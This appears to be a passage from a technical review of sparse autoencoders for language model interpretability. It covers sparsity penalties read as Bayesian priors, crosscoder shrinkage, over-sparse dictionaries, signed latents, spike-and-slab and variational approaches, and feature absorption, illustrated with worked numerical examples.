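A proper prior, such as the Laplace prior, is a probability distribution, so its total probability is 1. An L0 penalty alone does not define a proper prior, because it gives every nonzero strength the same density over an unlimited range, which makes the total infinite. A spike-and-slab prior fixes this by adding a probability distribution for the strengths of active latents.

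TopK is a constraint that, read as a prior, rules out any code with more than $k$ active latents and treats all other codes as equally likely, so it has the same problem with unlimited strengths. It also makes the latents dependent on one another, since each active latent leaves one fewer place for the others.

BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $b$ tokens, which fixes the average number of active latents per token (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch holds two tokens, with candidate strengths of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on the first and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token, and 2 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. A token's code therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch, which no prior on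 a single code can express. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces this selection, so a token's code no longer depends on the batch.

JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. In one dimension, this is equivalent to an L0 penalty of $\theta_i^2/2$, so doubling the threshold quadruples the penalty. These penalties are not priors in the strict sense, because they are learned from the data rather than fixed beforehand.

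| Rule | What it charges or limits | Result for $x = 1.2$ | Result for $x = 3$ | Proper prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weight 1 | Total strength | 0.2 | 2 | Yes, Laplace |
| L0, cost 1 | Each active latent | 0 | 3 | Only with a distribution for strengths |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.41 | Strengths below the threshold | 0 | 3 | Like L0, with a learned cost per latent |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | Number active per token | 1.2 | 3 | No, a constraint |
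| BatchTopK | Average number active | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch | No, a constraint on the batch |
| Gated, gate penalty 1 | Strength in the gate only | 1.2 | 3 | No single prior |

### Features that seemed unique to a chat model

Shrinkage can change which features researchers think a model has. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one strength but two directions, one for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that an L1 penalty can make the length of a latent's base-model direction nearly zero even when both models share the feature. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that chat training created it.

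The L1 crosscoder penalizes each latent by its strength multiplied by the sum of its two directions' lengths. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's whenever it appears. The penalty applies separately to each contribution, so with a penalty weight of 1 the one-dimensional rule reduces them to 2 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the missing 0.8 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

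The other fault, Latent Decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty doesn't depend on how many latents are active. A shared latent that contributes 2 to each model adds 4 to the penalty, and so does a pair of chat-only and base-only latents that contribute 2 each, so L1 doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active latents and the pair uses two instead of one.

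To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active latents per token. For each latent that appeared to be chat-only, they calculated the scaling that best fit the base model's activations and divided it by the scaling that best fit the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They computed it separately on the reconstruction errors, where Complete Shrinkage would show up, and on the reconstructions, where Latent Decoupling would. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed at least one of these tests, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both.

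An intervention gave similar results. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activation, ran it through the chat model's later layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's usual output. They ranked the BatchTopK latents by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction. Near the start of a response, the top half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents reduced the divergence by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. When they ranked the L1 latents the same way, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

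The L1 crosscoder still captured the difference between the models. With all latents added, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by nearly the same amount, 78% near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by the two ratios instead, the top half almost matched BatchTopK. So the penalty mainly affected what researchers could conclude from the lengths of the directions. The study covers mostly the middle layers of small models, and neither crosscoder can distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to appear on different inputs.

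### Too few active latents

Count-based rules avoid shrinkage but require someone to choose the count. Researchers often treat this choice as a trade-off, since fewer active latents make the code simpler but the reconstruction worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that setting the count too low also makes the latents themselves wrong.

They tested this with synthetic activations built from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features. With an average of 1.8 active latents, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature correlated with them, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these latents took on negative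 parts of that feature instead.

A small calculation shows the cause. Suppose feature 0 is present on 40% of tokens at strength 1, but the code has no place for it, so the offset supplies its average of 0.4. On tokens with feature 1, feature 0 is present 60% of the time, so the reconstruction is too low by 0.2 on average. Adding 0.2 of feature 0's direction to feature 1's latent removes this average shortfall and lowers the squared error on those tokens by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If feature 0 were present on only 20% of those tokens, the best addition would be −0.2. If the two features were independent, no addition would help. If the code had a place for feature 0, the correct latents would not leave this error.

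Researchers can't detect the mixing from reconstruction error, because mixing lowers the error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had 4.88. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. Setting the limit too high also mixed some latents, but many others were still correct, whereas a limit of 5 affected every latent. Starting with too high a limit and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the features, but starting too low and raising it did not fully recover them.

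Nobody knows the true count in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the true count. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the count fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best near 200.

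Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of them are too sparse. The evidence is only suggestive because the right number could differ by model, layer and dictionary size, and good classifier performance doesn't prove that the latents are correct. The similarity measure was also almost flat over a wide range of counts for one Gemma layer, so it is better at ruling out very low counts than at choosing the best one.

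### Opposite directions

Most SAEs also assume that strengths are never negative, so they treat a direction and its opposite as two separate features. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts, such as male and female, are opposite ends of a single axis. Their AbsTopK rule keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In one example, a latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

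In tests on four models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK or JumpReLU. The SAEs were also used to steer Qwen3-4B towards refusing harmful requests. In one layer, steering with AbsTopK raised the model's score on a safety benchmark from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU, and reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test slightly less than the other two did.

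Better scores don't show that the two signs usually have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues trained gated SAEs with signed strengths on two models and had judges examine latents without knowing which method had produced them. The judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's positive and negative sides, either in the signed SAEs or in any baseline. For example, one latent in Pythia-1B responded with opposite signs to the phrase "Parent Revolution" and to media outlets owned by Murdoch.

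SAEs with 16,384 signed latents explained about as much variance (within 2.5 percentage points) as gated SAEs with 32,768 ordinary latents, and had far fewer dead latents (ones that never fired). In interventions, a single signed latent changed the model's output in both directions, while pairs of "opposite" ordinary latents did not. Signed latents can therefore be useful for steering even when their positive and negative sides have no obvious relation.

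The ban on negative strengths may also explain some strange latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found pairs of latents with opposite directions in Gemma 2 SAEs, each active on 10 to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared with AbsTopK.

Dorrell solved the one-dimensional case with an L1 penalty, no negative strengths and a free offset. Suppose a quantity is 0 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 30% and 2 on 30%. With the offset at 0, one latent reproduces it exactly, at an average strength of $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$. With the offset at 1, two opposite latents also reproduce it exactly, one active only when the quantity is 0 and the other only when it is 2, at a total average strength of $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$.

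When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median, which minimises the total distance to the data. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise the best code generally needs two latents, and neither can be active on more than half the tokens, which matches what Sun and colleagues found. The match only partly supports Dorrell's derivation, which is for L1, because the pairs appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. In the example, a penalty on the number of active latents would favour the single latent, which is active on 60% of tokens, over the pair, which together are active on 70%.

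### Fixing the count or penalising strength

The main advantage of a fixed count is that researchers can choose how many latents are active. With L1, they set a weight and find out the count afterwards, and the same weight can give different counts on two models because their noise and feature strengths differ. TopK and BatchTopK make it easy to compare SAEs at the same count. They also avoid shrinking the latents' activations, so reconstruction is usually better, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results mean that better reconstruction at a low count is poor evidence of better latents.

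TopK also forces the same number of active latents on every token, simple or complex, and keeps weak ones to reach that number, whereas a penalty lets the number vary. A count limit also doesn't restrict how large the activations are, while a penalty on magnitude discourages large activations that partly cancel out.

Learned thresholds have some of the advantages of both. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct number of active features over a wide range of penalty weights. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, classifiers using JumpReLU and BatchTopK latents did similarly badly at low counts, but those using JumpReLU latents did much better at high counts. They suspect that a single count can be too high for some latents and too low for others, which separate thresholds can correct.

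L1 alone is a poor choice for reading feature strengths or comparing two models. JumpReLU is probably the better general default, though the direct comparison with BatchTopK used only synthetic data and a single layer of a small model. BatchTopK is still reasonable when having a known average number of active features matters, provided that researchers try several values and judge them by something other than reconstruction error.

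## Bayesian priors that give each feature a probability of being active

The MAP estimate marks each feature as active or inactive without showing whether the decision was close. A full posterior assigns a probability to every code that could have produced the activation. Adding up the probabilities of all the codes in which feature $i$ is active gives its posterior inclusion probability, $P(z_i \neq 0 \mid x)$. Two features with inclusion probabilities of 98% and 55% may both appear in the MAP code, but a researcher would rely more on the first. The posterior can also show that one of two features is probably active even when the activation doesn't determine which one.

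A Laplace prior gives exact zeros no probability, so every feature would have an inclusion probability of 100% on every activation. For inclusion probabilities to be lower than that, the prior has to assign some probability to exactly zero.

### A spike at zero

Mitchell and Beauchamp proposed such a prior in 1988, for choosing variables in a regression. In their spike-and-slab prior, a strength is exactly zero with probability $1-\pi$ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution (the slab). With a Gaussian slab of variance $s^2$, the prior is

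$$p(z_i) = (1-\pi)\,\delta_0(z_i) + \pi\,\mathcal N(z_i;\, 0,\, s^2),$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slab has a variance of 4 and the prior probability $\pi$ is 1%. Let $y$ be the activation's projection onto the feature's direction, after subtracting the offset. If the feature is inactive, $y$ is pure noise with variance 0.25. If it is active, the variance is $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two densities:

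$$\frac{P(\text{active} \mid y)}{P(\text{inactive} \mid y)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \cdot \frac{\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,4.25)}{\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,0.25)} .$$

At $y = 1$ the density is 0.172 if the feature is active and 0.108 if it is inactive, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 and the feature has about a 2% chance of being active. Noise rarely reaches 1, but inactive cases outnumber active ones by 99 to 1, so most projections of that size are noise. The factor is 17 at $y = 1.5$, which gives a chance of about 14%, and 452 at $y = 2$, which gives about 82%.

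The posterior mean strength is the inclusion probability times $\tfrac{4}{4.25}y$, the expected strength if the feature is active. It is about 0.01 at $y = 1$ and 2.82 at $y = 3$, so the weak feature shrinks almost to zero while the strong one shrinks by 6%. An L1 penalty would instead subtract the same amount from both.

These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed prior and noise level. At $y = 2$, cutting the prior probability to 0.1% lowers the result from 82% to 31%. Widening the slab to a variance of 100 instead lowers it to 60%, because the prior then puts more probability on much stronger features. Allowing only positive strengths, as most SAEs do, raises it to 90%. The noise level matters most. Raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 lowers the result from 82% to 2%. A dictionary's errors can be many times larger on some tokens than on others, so a model with one noise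 level for all tokens would be overconfident on some and underconfident on the rest.

### Two features that fit equally well

Now add a second feature that points almost the same way. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.96, 0.28)$, each with the same 1% prior, and let the activation be $(2, 0.286)$, which has a projection of 2 onto both. The posterior covers four cases:

| Active features | Probability |
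|---|---|
| Neither | 9.8% |
| Only the first | 44.9% |
| Only the second | 44.9% |
| Both | 0.4% |

Each feature's inclusion probability is now about 45%, down from the 82% it would have had alone, but the probability that at least one is active has risen to 90%. A researcher who kept only features above 50% would report neither. When a dictionary contains near-duplicates, it makes more sense to use the probability that at least one feature in the group is active.

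A single best code shows none of this. Here the two one-feature codes tie, and any small change in the activation breaks the tie. If the activation is $(2, 0)$, the projections are 2 and 1.92, and the most probable active set contains only the first feature. The inclusion probabilities, 57% and 31%, reflect the evidence more fairly. *GEMSS* (2026), a paper on regression, describes the general pattern, in which several small sets of variables explain the data about equally well and the posterior has a separate peak for each.

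### Relevance determination and the horseshoe

Two other priors also push weak features towards zero and leave strong ones nearly intact, but neither has a spike. Automatic relevance determination gives each strength its own Gaussian prior, $z_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \tau_i^2)$, and chooses the variances that maximise the probability of the data after averaging over all possible strengths. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the 1990s, and Michael Tipping's 2001 work on sparse Bayesian learning applied it to regression.

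For a single feature, $y$ then has variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, and the best fit makes this equal to $y^2$. Since a variance can't be negative,

$$\tau^2 = \max(0,\; y^2 - \sigma^2), \qquad \hat z = \begin{cases} y - \sigma^2/y & \text{if } |y| > \sigma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a projection is no larger than the noise's standard deviation, the variance goes to zero and the feature is removed. Above that cut-off, larger projections are reduced less. The cut-off is lenient: Gaussian noise exceeds one standard deviation about 32% of the time, so with perpendicular directions nearly a third of the absent features would be kept. The method does not include the prior belief that only 1% of features are active.

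All activations can also share the same variances, with one $\tau_i$ per latent for the whole dataset. A variance of zero then removes the latent from the dictionary instead of switching it off for one token.

The horseshoe, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott introduced in 2009, keeps the separate variances but puts a prior on them:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\; \tau_i^2 v^2), \qquad \tau_i \sim C^+(0, 1).$$

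Here $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which has a lot of probability near zero and a very heavy tail, and $v$ sets the overall scale. Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care*, explain that the peak at zero shrinks irrelevant weights, while the tail lets important ones stay large. They also consider the horseshoe more stable than spike-and-slab and say it needs less computation, because spike-and-slab requires careful choices of the mixture weight and the slab's variance. The horseshoe also has a setting, $v$, which determines how strongly it shrinks all the weights.

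The table shows the estimated strength under each rule when the noise standard deviation is 0.5. The spike-and-slab and horseshoe columns are posterior means, and the horseshoe has $v = 0.05$.

| Projection | L1, weight 1 | Spike-and-slab | Relevance determination | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.82 | 2.92 | 2.82 |

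Spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors give nearly the same estimates for strong features, but only spike-and-slab gives an inclusion probability, the probability that a feature is active. The horseshoe is continuous, like the Laplace prior, and Shin and Liu (2018) point out in *Neuronized Priors for Bayesian Sparse Linear Regression* that choosing variables with a continuous prior takes an extra step. Relevance determination does return exact zeros, but without inclusion probabilities.

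### Too many active sets to check

The two-feature example had four possible active sets. A dictionary of $K$ latents has $2^K$, and computing an exact inclusion probability requires summing over all of them. Even if we knew that exactly 80 of 16,000 latents were active, we would have to compare more than $10^{217}$ sets for every token.

Finding only the most probable set of active features is hard for the same reason. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives an SAE-like model from a prior with a point mass at zero and finds that computing the exact MAP code would require a search over active sets. It replaces the prior with a fixed number $k$ of active features, which gives the usual TopK constraint.

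Statisticians usually sample from the posterior instead, with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one plausible code to another and records how often each feature is active. Shin and Liu call the point-mass version "notoriously challenging" to approximate and offer a reformulation that samples faster. They write each coefficient as

$$\max(0,\; \alpha_i - \alpha_0)\, w_i,$$

with $\alpha_i$ and $w_i$ both Gaussian. The ReLU makes the coefficient exactly zero whenever $\alpha_i$ falls below $\alpha_0$, so setting $\alpha_0 = 2.33$ gives a 1% prior probability of being active, with no separate on-off variable to sample. One of their demonstrations is a housing dataset with ten candidate variables, which have 1,024 possible subsets. Running a chain for each of several billion activations, with thousands of latents, is a different proposition.

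### What variational inference puts in its place

Variational inference turns the sum into an optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(z)$ and looks for the member closest to the true posterior, by minimising the free energy

$$\mathcal F = -\,\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) - \log p(x).$$

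We compute the left-hand form because it needs only the likelihood and the prior. In the right-hand form, $\log p(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so lowering $\mathcal F$ must bring $q$ closer to the posterior. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder to output the parameters of $q$ in one pass.

Spike-and-slab fits into this scheme. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use it for both the prior and $q$. Their encoder gives each latent an activation probability $\omega$, along with a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for its slab. With a slab of variance 1 and a prior activation probability $\rho$, the KL term for one latent is

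$$\frac{\omega}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big) + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-\rho} + \omega\log\frac{\omega}{\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 1%, declaring a latent certainly active adds a penalty of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, not counting any penalty on its strength. This works much like an L0 penalty, except that a latent can also be 30% active and receive a smaller penalty. A random on-off switch has no useful gradient for training. *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026), which puts spike-and-slab priors on network weights, uses a common workaround and replaces the switch with a smooth random gate whose values lie between 0 and 1. Solomon and colleagues apply their model to damaged images, CT scans and heat flow.

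A simple $q$ can lose the uncertainty that made the posterior attractive. Most variational models use a factorised $q$, which treats the latents as independent given the activation. In the two-feature example, giving each feature an independent 45% chance would put about 20% on both being active and 30% on neither, compared with the true 0.4% and 9.8%. Minimising the KL divergence avoids this error by favouring one feature. The best factorised approximation gives one feature 79% and the other 3%, and the starting point of the optimisation determines which is which. Such a model may therefore give one feature a high inclusion probability even when the true posterior rates both features equally likely.

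### Noise before selection

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the simplest way of making a TopK SAE variational. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of 2,048 latents, samples a value for each from the corresponding Gaussian, and keeps the 256 largest values. A KL term pulls each latent's distribution towards a standard Gaussian. Baker and Li hoped that the noise would limit how much information each latent could carry and so lead the dictionary to learn more general features.

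The experiments used SAEs trained on the residual stream of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, with 13 random seeds for each main configuration. An ordinary TopK SAE explained 0.900 of the variance. With sampling, the SAE explained 0.329 at the best KL weight. Removing the KL term raised this only to 0.351, closing 3.9% of the gap to the TopK SAE, so sampling caused nearly all of the loss.

Noise largely determined which latents were selected. In an ordinary trained SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest values was 0.0001, while the smallest noise that the variational version allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Baker and Li took a model trained with noise of about 0.22, which explained 47% of the variance, encoded each token twice and compared the two active sets. The average Jaccard overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) was 0.109, or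 roughly 50 shared latents out of 256. Random selection would give 0.067, or 32 shared latents. About a quarter of the selected latents had a mean of zero and were selected only because of noise.

Reducing the noise to its minimum raised the variance explained to 0.749 and the overlap to 0.292, but didn't solve the problem. Replacing TopK with JumpReLU thresholds made the choice of features much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.71 at the same noise level. The SAE still explained only 0.785 of the variance, compared with 0.921 without sampling.

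Baker and Li also ran the model with the variance fixed at 1. In that case, the public code they examined skips the sampling step, and the KL term reduces to $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$, an ordinary L2 penalty. After matching five implementation details, such as how the decoder's weights are initialized, they found no difference between this model and a TopK SAE with the same penalty. An apparent benefit of a "variational" SAE can therefore come from such implementation details.

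The result is convincing for this design, but it doesn't test a spike-and-slab prior. A standard Gaussian prior has no probability mass at exactly zero. Its KL term is lowest when a latent has mean 0 and variance 1, so it pushes unused latents to be noisy. That noise is especially harmful here because the next step keeps only the largest values. Baker and Li suggest moving the noise into the on-off decision or using a spike-and-slab prior. Their experiments also cover only one layer of one small model, with one dictionary size and an unusually dense code.

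### VAEase

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from the same Gaussian prior and get much better results. They explain that an ordinary VAE makes a poor sparse coder because a latent that isn't needed for some input becomes noise of variance 1. The decoder can remove this noise only by setting that latent's weights to zero, which shuts the latent off for every other input too. The VAE ends up using the same active set for every input, much like relevance determination with shared variances.

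Their model, VAEase, changes one line. Before decoding, it multiplies each sampled strength by $1 - \sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation that the encoder assigned to that latent for that input:

$$\tilde z_i = (1 - \sigma_i)\, z_i .$$

An unused latent has $\sigma_i$ near 1, so its noise is multiplied by almost zero, while a latent in use has a small $\sigma_i$ and passes through nearly unchanged. The KL term acts as the sparsity penalty. It is almost zero for an unused latent and about 2.5 plus half the squared mean for a latent with $\sigma_i = 0.05$.

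On 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase had both the lowest reconstruction error and the fewest active latents:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| L1 SAE | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |

It also did well on synthetic data from three known four-dimensional subspaces, using 5, 4 and 4 latents. The TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7, even with $k$ set to 4, because it did not consistently use the same latents within each subspace.

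VAEase and the TopK model have the same prior, so their results don't conflict over whether Bayesian priors help. They differ in that noise can affect which latents Baker and Li's TopK model selects as active, while VAEase suppresses noise in latents that aren't in use. Lu and colleagues didn't study what VAEase's latents mean, so the table shows only that its code is sparser. VAEase also doesn't provide graded inclusion probabilities. The theory behind it covers the limit of very small reconstruction noise, where each latent's variance almost surely goes to one of two extremes, which effectively marks the latent as active or inactive.

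### On-off latents in Gemma

No published study appears to have fitted a spike-and-slab prior with varying strengths, or a horseshoe prior, to a language model's activations. Most neural-network studies that use these priors apply them to weights. Overweg and colleagues used a horseshoe to find which clinical measurements matter for predicting deaths in intensive care. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) applies a horseshoe to the weights of generative networks, and *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation* (2025) applies a spike-and-slab prior to the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits.

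*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) presents the closest match, a model called BeFOND in which every latent is either 0 or 1. Each latent has its own prior probability of being 1, and the model estimates the posterior probability for each activation. Unlike a spike-and-slab prior, this prior allows an active latent only one possible strength. The likelihood is Gaussian, with a separate learned noise variance for each entry of the activation, which relaxes the equal-variance assumption behind squared error.

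BeFOND starts from a guess at the probability that each latent is active and revises it over several steps, without using an encoder. Each step reduces the evidence for a latent to the extent that overlapping latents already account for the activation. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, wet grass is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

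A standard SAE encoder can't compute these inclusion probabilities exactly. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if a binary feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the right inclusion probability for every activation. In the two-feature example, the activations $(2, 0.286)$ and $(2, 0)$ have the same projection onto the first feature, but the probability that this feature is active is 45% for one and 57% for the other. The proof applies to ReLU, JumpReLU, some gated SAEs and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't apply to TopK, because whether a TopK latent is active depends on all the others.

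The tests used whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a budget of 50 million training tokens. With a dictionary of 524,288 latents, classifiers that used a single BeFOND latent averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same budget. On RAVEL, which measures whether an edit changes one attribute without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best of these SAEs scored 0.748. BeFOND also beat Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion tokens but used different preprocessing. The accuracy differences were smaller when each classifier used five latents.

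The inclusion probabilities can't explain all of BeFOND's results. Vafaii and colleagues tested another variational model that, like BeFOND, revises its estimates step by step, but trains its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the ordinary SAEs. BeFOND instead uses natural gradients, which measure an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities. With plain gradient descent, a feature present on one token in 10,000 is learned about 100 times more slowly than one present on one in 100. Under idealised conditions, natural gradients remove that difference. Explaining away also seems to contribute, since removing the interactions between latents made BeFOND recover fewer of the true directions on synthetic data, especially when features overlapped more.

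Better probabilities also can't make up for a poor dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026), who kept an SAE's dictionary, replaced its encoder with iterative inference, and still failed to recover the features. The Gemma scores also don't measure calibration, which is whether latents with an 80% inclusion probability are active 80% of the time. Measuring it requires synthetic data or labelled concepts, because nobody knows which features are truly active in a real language model. BeFOND takes more computation than a one-pass encoder, and its factorised posterior can be falsely confident about near-duplicates, as in the two-feature example. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add interactions between pairs of latents to represent such dependencies.

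## The assumption that features occur independently of one another

Most sparsity penalties are sums with one term per latent. If $c_i(z_i)$ is the term for latent $i$, the corresponding prior is a product:

$$p(z) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i c_i(z_i)\Big) = \prod_i e^{-c_i(z_i)} .$$

Statisticians call a prior factorised if it treats features as independent, so that whether one is active has no effect on the probability of another. An L1 or L0 penalty adds the same amount for a "corgi" latent whether or not a "dog" latent is active. TopK is not factorised, because its latents compete for a limited number of places, but it doesn't favour features that belong together either.

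Suppose a parent feature, such as "dog", occurs on 20% of tokens and a child feature, such as "corgi", on 5%, always with the parent. Even a factorised prior with the right frequency for each feature gets the combinations wrong:

| Features present | Actual frequency | Frequency under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 76% |
| Parent only | 15% | 19% |
| Child only | 0% | 4% |
| Both | 5% | 1% |

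### When the data override the prior

Fitted codes can be correlated even when the prior is factorised. If two features are present at strength 1 in perpendicular directions, leaving one out adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only $\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, an SAE that has learned both directions will activate both latents whenever both features are present, so its latents will be as correlated as the features.

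In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with two latents on two correlated synthetic features. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs. The second was present on 20% of the inputs that contained the first and on 10% of the rest. The SAE recovered both directions perfectly, despite the correlation and a weak L1 penalty. The result was the same when they swapped the 20% and the 10%, which made the correlation negative.

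When two features each sometimes occur alone, reconstruction error discourages mixing them in one latent. If the second feature's latent also contained the first feature's direction, the reconstruction would be wrong whenever the second feature occurred by itself. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so reconstruction error doesn't rule out a mixed latent on any token, and the sparsity penalty determines whether the dictionary learns one.

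### A cheaper code with the wrong features

With one faithful latent for each feature, the parent latent ("dog") is active on 20% of tokens and the child latent ("corgi") on 5%, for an average of 0.25 active latents per token. If the child latent's direction is instead the sum of the "dog" and "corgi" directions, and the parent latent switches off whenever the child latent is active, the reconstruction is the same. But the parent latent is then active on only 15% of tokens, and the average falls to 0.20. This code scores better on the objective, even though its "dog" latent is inactive on corgis.

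Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an L1 penalty rewards every step towards the wrong code. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the parent's and child's directions, perpendicular and of length 1, and let $\delta$ be the share of the parent's direction that the child latent has taken over. The parent latent's encoder weights are $d_p - \delta d_c$, and the child latent's direction is $d_c + \delta d_p$. On a token with both features, the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

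$$(1-\delta)\,d_p + (d_c + \delta d_p) = d_p + d_c ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average total strength is $0.15 + 0.05(2-\delta) = 0.25 - 0.05\delta$, so the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The child latent's direction also gets longer, but a penalty that takes length into account still falls, to about 0.22 at $\delta = 1$.

The prior still favors the wrong latents even if each latent has its own frequency. The average negative log prior is about 0.70 per token for the faithful latents and 0.62 for the wrong ones, because the wrong latents are closer to independent. They are never active together, while independence predicts that they would be active together on 0.75% of tokens. The faithful latents are active together on 5% of tokens, while independence predicts 1%. A prior with the true joint frequencies would favor neither code. It gives 0.61 for both,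 since each combination of features corresponds to exactly one combination of latents in either code.

### Absorption in real dictionaries

In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that contain the feature, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first produced it with four synthetic features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained the child.

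To look for absorption in language models, researchers used a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. One public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it is about five times as active on this token as the main latent is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but doing so had no significant effect when the researchers had first removed only its "starts with S" component.

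The same study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are probably too low, because the measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Absorption can also be partial, and it does not require a strict hierarchy. In a synthetic test where the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent had a strength of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone but only 0.67 when the child was also present.

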